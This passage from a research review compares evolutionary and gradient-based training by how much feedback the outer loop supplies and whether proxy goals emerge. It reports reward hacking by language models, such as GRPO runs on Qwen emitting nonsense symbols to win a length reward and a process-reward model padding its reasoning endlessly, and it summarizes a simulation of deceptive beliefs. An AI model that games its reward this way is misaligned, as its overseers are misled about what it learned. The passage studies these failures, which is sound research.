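It doesn't test feedback bandwidth either, because it compares no outer-loop change with one particular kind, in which mothers revise the rewards and experience alters inheritance directly. Each birth passes on up to six separate signals, up or down, whereas natural selection has only the number of births. These signals record whether a mother earned more reward than expected, not whether the reward helped her reproduce. They are linked to fitness because mothers who waste less time on coins have more children, so their revisions spread. All the Ents also share one learned policy, so an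 Ent's own coefficients barely affect its behaviour, and ordinary selection on those coefficients would have had little to act on.

In the last row of the table, bodies could evolve and coins increased slowly. Unexpectedly, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and their numbers grew until they were collecting nearly all the coins again. Their new bodies could sustain the habit of collecting coins. Bailey considers calling this reward hacking but settles on "reward co-operation". When coins increased faster, every population collapsed before its bodies had changed much.

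In another experiment, coins acted as vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The coin coefficient reached its maximum of 1 in all 12 populations, while the coefficient for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.04 with weak vitamins and to 0.13 with strong ones. These populations had acquired a reward because it accompanied reproduction, which is how a proxy goal begins. Bailey did not test how much the new reward would harm the populations if the vitamins' benefits were then removed.

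*Habitats* (2026) takes the revision of rewards further from biology. Only the reward programs evolve, and each new program trains a new policy. A language model plans the next generation after reading the current programs, a grid of how every agent performed, the list of survivors and a report on the population's health. This gives the outer loop much more information than a fitness score would. But one of the main figures in the health report is how well policies perform on their own rewards, which can be high even when those rewards are bad.

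### Making fitness the reward

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of evolving a reward by supplying fitness itself. Their method, EvER, pays an agent at each step according to the copies of its genes in the living population:

reward = Σ (share of genes in common), summed over all living agents

Counting itself, an agent with two living relatives that each share half its genes receives a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When it dies, it receives a final reward that estimates how well its genes will do afterwards. The genes only mark kinship and don't encode the reward or the policy, so reinforcement learning alone shapes the agents' behavior and there is no outer loop.

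The simplest version starts with five agents on a 50 × 50 grid, each founding a family. They attack their neighbours, gather food and reproduce once they have stored enough. Over training, they learned first to survive, then to reproduce, and later to spare their relatives. In the end, old infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food. When the experimenters blocked attacks within a family at this stage, the family did worse in the long run.

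Abrantes and colleagues compared EvER with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its random perturbations. Each method trained a 23,616-parameter network on 20 processors. EvER produced larger populations and longer lives, and its two best families quickly drove the two best CMA-ES families to extinction when they met.

Feedback density is one of several differences between EvER and CMA-ES, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. EvER receives a reward at every step, while CMA-ES receives one score per episode. The two methods also assign credit differently, and CMA-ES was not designed for opponents that keep changing. Nor did they have the same objective throughout, because Abrantes and colleagues changed the CMA-ES score partway from total family size over time to family size at the end.

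A less prominent comparison by Abrantes and colleagues comes closer to varying density alone. To speed up training, they sometimes used a "sugary" reward that counts the food relatives collect instead of the relatives themselves. This gives faster feedback, because food is counted as soon as it is collected, while a family that forages badly takes time to starve. Larger networks went through the same four stages with either reward, but progress was slower and less even with the original one. The two rewards are nearly equivalent in this world because more food means more relatives. If families could hoard food without growing, the denser reward would train agents to pursue a proxy. Abrantes and colleagues did not test such a world, so they could not measure this downside of denser feedback.

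Other papers connect rewards to fitness differently. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes three rewards based on the survival or spread of an agent's genes, but leaves experiments to future work. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) keeps two populations, one of policies and one of reward networks. Policies compete on each agent's own score, while reward networks compete on the whole group's score. An agent can therefore inherit a preference for behavior that lowers its own score and raises the group's. Whether that counts as divergence depends on which score one treats as the selected outcome.

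### Evolving where learning starts

The outer loop can also change a network's starting weights without changing the reward. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) calls its version of this evolutionary conditioning. Each network trains briefly by gradient descent, and the experimenters score the result. The best three networks become parents, but their children receive the weights their parents had before training, plus random noise. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning affects which networks reproduce, but their offspring don't inherit what they learned.

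One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. An ordinary genetic algorithm and ordinary gradient descent both reached 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, a network lasted about five steps, no better than an untrained one. In a second task, networks learned facts such as "a canary can fly", and 4,000 generations cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

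The poor scores are not divergence from fitness, because selection acted only on how well networks did after training, not on their ability at birth. Midler and Pan Vazquez also kept the task the same throughout, so a proxy would not have been visible even if one had existed.

In the pole task, the population shrank from 1,000 networks to 10 during the run to save computation. The number of parents stayed at three, so selection intensity fell from about three to about one, which means the change does not test the effect of population size alone.

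A reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias* at the journal eLife questioned whether selection had any effect, and asked for a control that repeatedly trains a network briefly and adds noise, without selection. The missing control matters for any experiment on bandwidth because without it one can't tell how much of the result came through the outer loop's feedback. A second reviewer noted that three parents is far fewer than usual and thought the method rediscovered ES-MAML, which trains starting weights with an evolution strategy.

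### Whether a direct test exists

A direct test would vary population size, fitness noise or feedback density on its own in agents that learn during their lives, and measure how far their goals diverge from fitness. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that does both, though several come close to doing one or the other.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes the experiments that come closest to varying population size alone. Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute evolved agents with small neural networks in grid worlds of different sizes, the largest with tens of thousands of agents. Useful habits, such as long trips between food and water, lasted in large worlds but sometimes appeared and then vanished in small ones. This fits the theory of drift, but the larger populations also had larger worlds. The agents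 also have no reward and do not learn, so the results concern what they could do, not what they pursued.

*How to Shift Bias* extends Hinton and Nowlan's idea and varies noise on its own. A population of 1,000 learners inherits biases about the answer to a problem and evolves for 10,000 generations at one of three noise levels. Noise lowered the final level of fitness but hardly affected how fast fitness rose. The experiment also tracks how correct the inherited biases are. However, the noise is in the problem that individuals learn, so it disrupts the inner loop as well as the fitness score. The biases are also closer to beliefs than to goals, which matters because Yudkowsky argues that training corrects beliefs and goals differently.

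*Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) has the same limitation. When the experimenters made the rewards that agents learn from more variable, lower learning rates evolved. Learning more slowly makes sense when rewards are unreliable, but this result is little evidence of what happens when the outer loop's own score is unreliable.

The nearest miss is Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, which varies selection strength by itself and measures the damage. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs. A belief has a test score and a true value, and a deceptive belief scores well while its true value is negative. A model with average test score F becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

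e^(βF)

where β is the strength of selection. If one model scores half a point more than another, it is 1.6 times as likely to be chosen when β = 1, and about 1,800 times as likely when β = 15. A low β therefore resembles fitness noise, because it makes reproduction depend more on luck.

In the simplest version, β had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which was 19% to 21% across the whole range of β. This version had no mutation, so selection could only choose among the beliefs already present, and even weak selection eventually reached about the same result. The correlation between test scores and true value mattered far more. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose from 25% at the start to about 35%, and with a perfect correlation they disappeared.

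With mutation supplying new variants, test scores rose as selection strength β increased, while average true value fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15. The drop is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if a weaker optimizer exploits a faulty score less.

Eicher's models never learn or act, and selection favours the test score rather than true value. In AI training terms, this simulates reward hacking. It can't show whether agents selected on a correct score would pursue a proxy for it.

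Simulations also need a better unit for divergence than extinction or a plot of reward weights. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) offers one in a model of AI systems whose copies people keep or discard: the long-run growth a lineage loses by departing from the behaviour that selection favours. Suppose one action pays off in a fraction *p* of generations and another in the rest, and only copies that took the right action survive. If a fraction *f* of the copies takes the first action, the lineage grows fastest when *f* = *p*. Any other mix costs

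*p* log₂(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

bits per generation, which is the KL divergence between the two mixes. With *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.95, the cost is 0.2 bits, so the lineage falls behind the best one by about 13% each generation. With *f* = 1, it dies out the first time the other action pays.

In this model, every copy faces the same conditions in a given generation. A larger population averages out only the luck that affects individuals separately, so having more copies doesn't protect a lineage here. The same would hold in a foraging world where a drought hits everyone at once.

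## Language models trained by evolution strategies and by gradients

Several groups have trained the same language model on the same task with both ES and GRPO. They were interested in ES because it saves memory by avoiding backpropagation. Both methods adjust the finished model directly, so indirect control cannot explain any difference between them.

GRPO and evolution strategies (ES) both score a set of responses and convert the rewards to z-scores. With one reward per response, their feedback density is the same. GRPO uses the z-scores in a policy gradient, while ES uses them to weight random perturbations. Much less of the information in the rewards ends up in a useful change to the weights with ES, so ES has the lower feedback bandwidth even when both methods use the same number of scores.

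### Rewarding short answers

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies and a gradient method to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, basing the reward only on response length. The two training prompts were a request for 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. They tested the model on eight other prompts, such as a request for the capital of France. Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt at each of 1,000 iterations, and each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

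GRPO often includes a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. Qiu and colleagues tried GRPO without the penalty (β = 0) and with ten values of β from 0.01 to 1. When β was 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing a few nonsense symbols instead of words. ES had no such penalty and did not hack the reward in any reported run. The table shows the settings whose average reward was above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

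| Setting | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | None |

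These averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, which probably explains why GRPO seems to have stayed closer to the starting model without a penalty than with one.

ES scored as well as GRPO, so it did not avoid hacking merely by learning less. But with so few runs, it may have avoided hacking by chance. At each of the two lowest values of β, at least one of GRPO's four runs hacked the reward, which makes at least two runs in eight. If each ES run had the same 25% chance of hacking, there would still be about a 10% chance that none of the eight in the table did. The gap in KL divergence is also less certain than it looks, because between the two best-scoring settings it is 0.78, which is less than two standard errors.

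GRPO's learning rate mattered too. At the two lowest rates that Qiu and colleagues tried, GRPO hardly changed the length of the model's answers. It reached rewards comparable to those of ES only at the highest rate with little or no penalty, and the nonsense appeared under those same settings. With a slightly larger β of 0.0167, all four runs reached a high reward without hacking. Using gradients therefore did not make hacking inevitable, even on this task.

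Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that averaging over perturbed copies penalizes fragile exploits, which assumes that the nonsense answers are fragile. A test that needs little compute would be to take a GRPO model that had hacked the reward, perturb its weights by the amount ES uses, and see whether the reward falls. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for the related idea that ES works by smoothing a jagged reward landscape.

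Their second explanation is that the two methods explore in different places. GRPO samples each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so every token is another chance to find a hack by accident. ES puts all its randomness into the weights. Each perturbed copy then uses greedy decoding, always picking its most likely next token.

If the starting model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering either prompt with symbols, GRPO, which draws 60 responses per iteration, will produce such an answer about once every 17 iterations. When the answer scores well, GRPO will make those exact symbols more likely. ES won't produce the answer until a perturbation makes it a copy's first choice. On this account, ES avoids the hack because it rarely produces it, and feedback bandwidth matters little. Running ES with randomly drawn tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

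A KL penalty can also do harm. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced hacking. A penalty with β = 0.3 cancelled that reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the model close to its initial mix of good and bad solutions, which helps only if training would otherwise have produced a worse mix.

The nonsense answers are an example of reward hacking, not of a proxy goal, because Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers and the model gave them. The experiment does not show whether ES and GRPO would differ when the reward is correct.

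### How well each method learns the task

Any claim that one optimizer has better side effects than another depends on a fair comparison of their task accuracy, and the published results conflict. The standard task is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues found that ES beat every version of GRPO they tried on all seven models. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ES reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the best version of GRPO.

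Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by four points or less. Its one larger lead was on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES reached 15.2%.

The two groups' ES results for that model nearly agree, with Qiu and colleagues measuring 16.8%. Their best version of GRPO, however, reached only 14.9%, less than half of Abdi and colleagues' result. Most of the disagreement about this model is therefore about GRPO, whose results depend heavily on implementation. In Qiu and colleagues' own experiments, Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored from 13.9% to 31.0% depending on the version of GRPO. The rate of reward hacking could be just as sensitive to implementation, so generalizing from a single version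 would be risky.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy neared its peak after about 200 iterations. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas it stayed level with GRPO.

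After 500 iterations, ES had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO. About 95% of GRPO's changes were smaller than a millionth, whereas ES had changed nearly all the weights. Abdi and colleagues blame the forgetting on these large, dense changes. But their GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting, and they measured forgetting on only one benchmark and one model.

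Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks, both singly and in sequence: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On single tasks, 300 steps of ES beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points. In sequence, 300 steps per task caused sharp losses on earlier tasks, so they cut ES to 100 steps. With 100 steps, ES was slightly better than GRPO on three of the four single tasks and 6.8 points worse on chemistry.

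The next table compares the two methods after all four tasks. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

| Measure | Starting model | After ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval accuracy | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Distance moved by the weights | 0 | 173 | 1.84 |
| Off-task drift ÷ on-task drift | – | 0.53 ± 0.41 | 0.23 ± 0.11 |

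Training with evolution strategies (ES) lowered general-knowledge scores by 3.7 points, while training with GRPO, a gradient method, raised them by 0.8. Instruction-following scores rose under ES and fell under GRPO. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, depending on the stage of training. Nearly all of that distance was a random walk, as the theory of drift predicts.

The last row shows how much the model's outputs drifted. After training on one task, Hoy and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model's new and old responses on that task and on the other three, then divided the off-task average by the on-task figure. The ratio for ES was more than twice that for GRPO, but with three seeds and a wide spread, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. GRPO also drifted off-task in one of its three runs, where training on chemistry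 shifted the model's BoolQ responses by 4.4, against less than 0.04 in the other two.

Accuracy on earlier tasks followed the same pattern as MMLU. After training on the three later tasks, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% with ES but rose from 69.2% to 70.5% with GRPO. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and again rose slightly with GRPO.

It is less clear that the distance the weights move causes forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues blended the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals. They also pushed models further along each method's direction of change. Over the same distance, MMLU and IFEval scores fell faster along GRPO's direction than along ES's, because GRPO's changes are concentrated on weights that affect behaviour. The models' behaviour therefore differs less than a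 hundredfold difference in distance would suggest.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes the link. When its experiments kept only the larger changes that ES had made, the models still performed well on the trained task. Under suitable training settings, they also kept most of their other abilities. The paper attributes the earlier findings to overfitting on small training sets, and Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both used only 200 examples per task.

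If overfitting causes the forgetting, more training examples should reduce it even when the weights move just as far. If random drift causes it, a larger population should reduce it even with the same 200 examples, because four times as many perturbed copies would halve the distance the weights move. The steady fall in performance on HellaSwag after Countdown had levelled off fits both explanations, because both overfitting and drift would continue.

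Forgetting is a loss of competence. A model that scores 3.7 points lower on MMLU has not started to pursue something else.

### Changing the number of perturbed copies

Comparisons of ES with GRPO change the whole optimizer, whereas the population-size sweep by Dailey and colleagues changed only the number of copies. The gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies, but the sweep has two limits as a test of feedback bandwidth. Dailey and colleagues measured single updates from a run that had used 30 copies throughout, so their results do not show where a model would end up after hundreds of updates with four copies each. They also measured only reward on the training problems. Models trained with 30 and 120 copies could improve equally fast on Sudoku but differ in how much else they had forgotten or in which of several equally rewarded strategies they had learned.

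That range is still useful to an experimenter, because above about 30 copies the model's competence should stay roughly the same while drift varies. If drift affects which goals a model acquires, the effect would be easiest to see there. Below 30, a smaller population slows learning, so any change in the model's goals would be mixed with a change in its competence. But the threshold of 30 comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on one language task, and would need checking for any other set-up.

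Dailey and colleagues also found that fitness can be noisy even without random token sampling. Their models used greedy decoding, so the same weights always gave the same answers. But when they moved a model gradually in a random direction, its score jumped up and down over distances much smaller than a normal perturbation. A tiny change in the weights can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer. The score was more erratic on 50 problems than on 800, so an experimenter can adjust the noise by changing the number of problems per evaluation.

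This jaggedness explains why the Sudoku model improved much more slowly with very small perturbations (σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025 instead of 0.001), even though more of the copies beat their parent. The real differences between the copies were too small to stand out from the jumps.

### How many different solutions survive training

The two methods also differ in how many kinds of correct answer a model can still produce. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 questions, and another always solves 60 of them and never the rest. The second model scores higher at *k* = 1, with 60% against 10%, but the first scores higher at *k* = 32, with 97% against 60%.

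*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On school maths problems, the two methods usually performed about equally at *k* = 2, and ES led at higher values. With enough samples, some of the starting models outperformed their reinforcement-learning versions, but none outperformed its ES version. For the largest models, the comparison used reinforcement-learning models published by other groups, so differences in training recipes may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

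*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports the same pattern with matched computation. After training on school maths, GRPO models were worse than their starting models at both *k* = 16 and *k* = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO still produced larger average gains at *k* = 1.

The narrowing under GRPO resembles what Barzdukas and colleagues proved for a simplified policy gradient, in which the more common of two equally rewarded policies becomes even more common. If the same applies to a proxy goal and an intended goal that are rewarded equally throughout training, GRPO would tend to commit a model to whichever goal it already followed more often, while ES would preserve more of both. An ES model would not necessarily be safer, because it might follow the intended goal in one response and the proxy in the next.

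Here too, greedy decoding may matter more than the way ES estimates its updates. Hayes and colleagues trained with the software that Qiu and colleagues released. If the perturbed copies of the model always give their most likely answer, a copy earns full reward once the right answer is slightly more likely than any other, and making it more likely still earns nothing extra. GRPO samples its answers, so its average reward keeps rising until the model gives the right answer every time.

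### Sparse and dense rewards with the same optimizer

A student project at Stanford kept the optimizer fixed and varied feedback density. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with GRPO and three kinds of reward. The outcome reward checks the final answer. The process reward scores each line of reasoning, using a separate model that estimates whether the line is on a correct path. The distillation reward scores each token by how much more likely a larger model, Qwen3-8B, considers it than the student does:

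reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Gernitis wanted to test whether denser rewards supply more bits and so need a larger LoRA correction to store them. The project's 54 runs covered corrections of five ranks, from 1 to 256, and training of all the weights, with three seeds for each combination.

| Reward | How often it arrives | What it relies on | Accuracy, from a start of 37.5% |
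|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Once per answer | The correct answer | 52% |
| Process | Once per line | A model's opinion of each line | Peak of 48%, then 0% |
| Distillation | Once per token | A larger model's probabilities | 43% |

Rank made no detectable difference with any of the three rewards. The runs were too short to support Gernitis's conclusion that the amount of information in a reward does not determine how large a correction it needs. Each run used 100 steps of 16 answers, so the outcome reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. Distillation supplied up to about 2.5 million token scores. A rank-1 correction to this model has roughly a million parameters, so it could store about 2 million bits at the two bits per parameter that Gernitis assumes. Even if each token score carried one useful bit, distillation would have supplied only slightly more information than the rank-1 correction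 could store. The test also had only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

The collapse of the process reward is much clearer, because it happened in all 18 runs. Accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40. The responses then grew to the 1,536-token limit, and by step 80 the model had learned to write line after line of plausible reasoning and had stopped giving final answers.

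The collapse began with how GRPO assigned credit. Gernitis normalized the line scores within each group of answers and credited every token with the sum of the scores from that point on. A sum of many scores varies more than a single score. If the scores were independent, a sum of 81 would have nine times the spread. At its peak, the spread of the credits was about 9 for the process reward, 1 for distillation and 0.6 for the outcome reward, so the process runs were in effect training with a far higher learning rate. The peak came at step 28 on average, while answers were still fairly short. The model then learned to add lines, which increased its total as long as they scored above average.

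This resembles the problem with rewarding an agent for each key it picks up when the aim is to open chests. Lines of reasoning normally accompany a correct answer, and the process reward was based on the lines. All the runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but it didn't prevent the collapse. That weight was three times the one at which Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs had stopped hacking, although the two projects may have calculated the penalty differently.

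Frequent feedback alone does not explain the failure, since distillation gave feedback far more often and remained stable. Distillation also made the trained model's responses grow towards the token limit, but the larger model it imitated finishes its long solutions with an answer. Distillation's weakness was a lower limit on performance, because it rewarded resemblance to the larger model instead of correctness.

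The three rewards also differ in what they measure and in how GRPO turns them into credit. If Gernitis had added up the same line scores and delivered the total at the end, feedback would have been as sparse as the outcome reward, but an answer with more above-average lines would still have received a higher reward. The incentive to pad therefore came from what the reward counted. Isolating the effect of density would require keeping the total reward for every possible answer fixed and changing only when the model receives it.

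## Ways to narrow or widen the outer loop, and what else each one changes

Gernitis set out to vary how often a reward arrived, but also changed what earned it. Most ways of changing feedback have side effects like this. They also affect different parts of feedback bandwidth: the number of bits in the scores, how well the optimizer can direct an update among the parameters, and how much information the genomes keep. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers, which inherit a few reward weights and learn everything else, are a convenient example.

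### Population size and the fraction that reproduces

Population size is the number of agents the program creates and scores in each generation. A larger population supplies more bits per generation, and its genomes keep more of them because drift is weaker.

Widening the loop by adding perturbed copies takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with about 3.3 million weights to recognize handwritten digits and compared each ES update with the exact gradient. With 10,000 perturbed copies, the correlation was 3.9%. Reaching 20% took about 274,000 copies. Both correlations are about 70% of what the formulas for a noiseless straight slope predict, so the correlation grew roughly with the square root of the population.

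Larger populations also try more new rewards. Suppose one birth in 1,000 produces a forager with a useful new reward. A population of 100 has about a 10% chance of producing one in a given generation, while a population of 10,000 produces about ten. If the larger population ends up with better goals, the reason may be that selection had more rewards to choose from.

A larger population also takes more computing time. Kanagawa and Doya needed 10 to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor for one run with 100 to 200 agents. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of agents, a run with a hundred times as many would take about a month and a half. If both populations were instead given the same computing time, the larger one would go through only a hundredth as many generations.

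In some designs, changing the population size also changes something else. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) tried populations of two to eight networks and found no trend in accuracy. But a larger population also gave each offspring a smaller share of the training data, which could have hidden a benefit. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, population size results from births, deaths and the food supply, so an experimenter can't set it directly. Adding food to get more agents also makes survival easier and selection weaker.

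Changing the fraction of agents that reproduce takes no extra computing. Breeding from the best half sets a ceiling of 1 bit per agent, and breeding from the best 1% raises it to 6.6 bits. However, drift depends on the number of parents rather than the total number of agents. With 1,000 agents, going from 500 parents to 10 makes selection about 3.3 times as strong but cuts the number of parents by a factor of 50. Selection's power to remove small errors depends roughly on selection strength times the number of parents, which falls by a factor of 15. The population therefore improves faster at first but keeps more small errors in its rewards. Hledík and colleagues add that very strong selection reduces the total long-run improvement, as the population loses its variety. Because this setting moves two parts of bandwidth in opposite directions, it is better to hold it constant.

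### Noise and fewer trials

The simplest way to narrow the loop is to add a random number to each agent's score. This lowers the number of bits per score without changing the agents, their world or the amount of computation.

The main side effect of noise is slower progress, which leaves agents less fit at the end of a run. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proved that on smooth, bowl-shaped functions, no optimizer using only noisy scores can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of evaluations. With noisy gradients, the error can shrink as 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many evaluations with scores, but only ten times as many with gradients. The bound also implies that doubling the standard deviation of the noise can quadruple the number of evaluations needed. An experimenter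 who compares runs with different noise levels after the same number of generations would therefore be comparing well-trained agents with poorly trained ones.

Testing each agent fewer times also makes its score noisier and uses less compute, but the noise depends on the agent's goal. Suppose 2% of worlds contain sugar without nourishment, and only sugar-seekers do badly in them. An agent tested in 100 worlds has an 87% chance of encountering at least one such world, while an agent tested in ten has an 18% chance. With ten tests, most sugar-seekers are never penalized, and the few that are penalized lose a lot. Selection that uses only ranks or pass marks could then penalize sugar-seekers less on average.

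Whether agents share their tests also matters. Zhang and colleagues normally scored all the copies in a generation on the same 50 images. When each copy had its own random images, accuracy after 2,000 updates was 97.44% instead of 96.99%, probably because each update drew on more of the data. Adding noise to the finished score avoids both complications.

### Coarser scores

An experimenter can also replace exact scores with ranks or a pass/fail verdict. A full ranking of 30 agents carries up to log₂(30!), or about 108 bits, compared with 27 bits for a list of the best 15. If selection keeps the best half, switching from exact scores to ranks changes nothing, because selection depends only on which agents are in that half.

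Coarsening scores does less harm when they are noisy, because much of the detail it discards is luck. Jamieson and colleagues proved that under typical noise, an optimizer that uses only which of two candidates did better can match the 1/√T rate, although their guarantee is weaker when there are many parameters.

Coarser scores can even help. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used ES to evolve learning rules across many tasks. It tested perturbations in opposite pairs and kept only which of the two did better. In preliminary experiments, this made training more stable and improved performance. Rewards were on different scales across tasks, and discarding the size of the difference within each pair gave each task equal weight.

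Coarsening the feedback also changes what selection favours. Ranking discards the size of a win, so an exploit that scores a hundred times as much as honest foraging gains no more than one that scores slightly better. Reward hacking might then decrease for a reason unrelated to bandwidth. A pass mark favours reliability. If passing takes five pieces of food, a forager that always finds six will always pass, while one that finds 20 half the time and none otherwise will pass only half the time, despite its higher average. The bandwidth of a fixed pass mark also changes during the run, because verdicts carry little information once nearly all the agents pass.

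### Separate scores for separate traits

Suppose fitness is the sum of ten independent traits, each with as much luck as heritable variation. The total score carries ½ log₂(1 + 10/10) = 0.5 bits per agent, while a separate score for each trait carries 0.5 bits per trait, or 5 bits in all.

Whether the outer loop can use the extra bits depends on the optimizer. If ES calculates an update from each of the ten traits' raw scores and adds the updates together, the result is identical to the update from the total score. To do better, ES needs information about which genes affect which traits, so that it can ignore chance variation in the other nine traits when it updates the genes for one. Supplying that information improves credit assignment as well as increasing the number of bits.

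Lexicase selection chooses each parent by going through the tests in random order and keeping only the remaining candidates that score best on each one. An agent that excels at one unusual thing can therefore become a parent despite a mediocre total score. Selection on total score would lose such specialists, so comparing the two methods would change the kind of agent selected as well as the amount of feedback.

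The experimenter also has to choose which traits to score, and a score for food eaten can teach agents to eat even when eating doesn't help. The separate scores should at least add up to the original fitness.

### Longer genomes

A longer genome gives selection more parameters to set but no more information about performance. The same scores therefore provide fewer bits per parameter, and the genome can drift in more directions.

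A forager's genome can be lengthened in two ways. The first is to use more bits for each reward weight. With two bits, a weight can take only four values between −10 and 10, while with eight bits it can be adjusted in steps of 0.08. This makes the goals more precise but doesn't add new kinds of goal. The second is to add a weight, such as one for energy gained, which lets selection reward nourishment itself instead of eating.

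*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) shows how much richer a goal can become when the inherited reward function is a neural network that receives the agent's whole life history. In one task, agents had to find an invisible target that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The reward function could encourage them to explore places they hadn't visited, which no fixed weight on food or movement could do. So if agents with longer genomes pursue fewer proxies, the experimenter can't tell whether selection tuned their rewards better or the longer genomes made better rewards possible.

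Another option is to keep the genome the same but test only part of it in each copy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only 5,000 of the 3.3 million weights in each copy. ES then needed 50,000 copies to perform as well as it had with 10,000 copies in which every weight was changed.

### Gradients passed back through a lifetime

At the wide end, the program can calculate how each inherited parameter affected the agent's success. A small change in a reward weight alters every learning update, which alters the agent's later actions and so its fitness. Zheng and colleagues multiply these effects together:

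gradient for a reward weight = lifetime return × (effect of policy on actions) × (effect of reward weight on policy)

Here the lifetime return is the total reward for the task from that point on. Each inherited parameter gets its own correction from a single life, so credit assignment is much better than under selection.

The method also restricts the experiment. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) points out that it needs continuous parameters and a short, differentiable inner loop. The system in that paper avoids these requirements. A model writes reward programs, an agent trains on each one, and GRPO updates the model using only the agent's final score. This outer loop is gradient-based but still receives only one number per lifetime.

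Long lifetimes are a serious problem because an agent may make thousands of learning updates, too many to trace the gradient back through. Zheng and colleagues therefore traced it through only a limited number and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most methods of this kind account for only the next one or few updates. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues note that cutting the calculation short biases the gradient.

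Jackson and colleagues told a learning rule how much of an agent's lifetime remained, then trained the rule either with gradients computed over only part of a lifetime or with evolution strategies (ES), which scored whole lifetimes. With ES, the rule learned to keep agents exploring for longer when they had longer to live. With gradients, it showed no consistent adjustment to lifespan, and agents performed worse than with ES at every lifespan tested. In an experiment on proxy goals, the shortened gradients could produce more proxies that would be wrongly attributed to the gradients' wider feedback.

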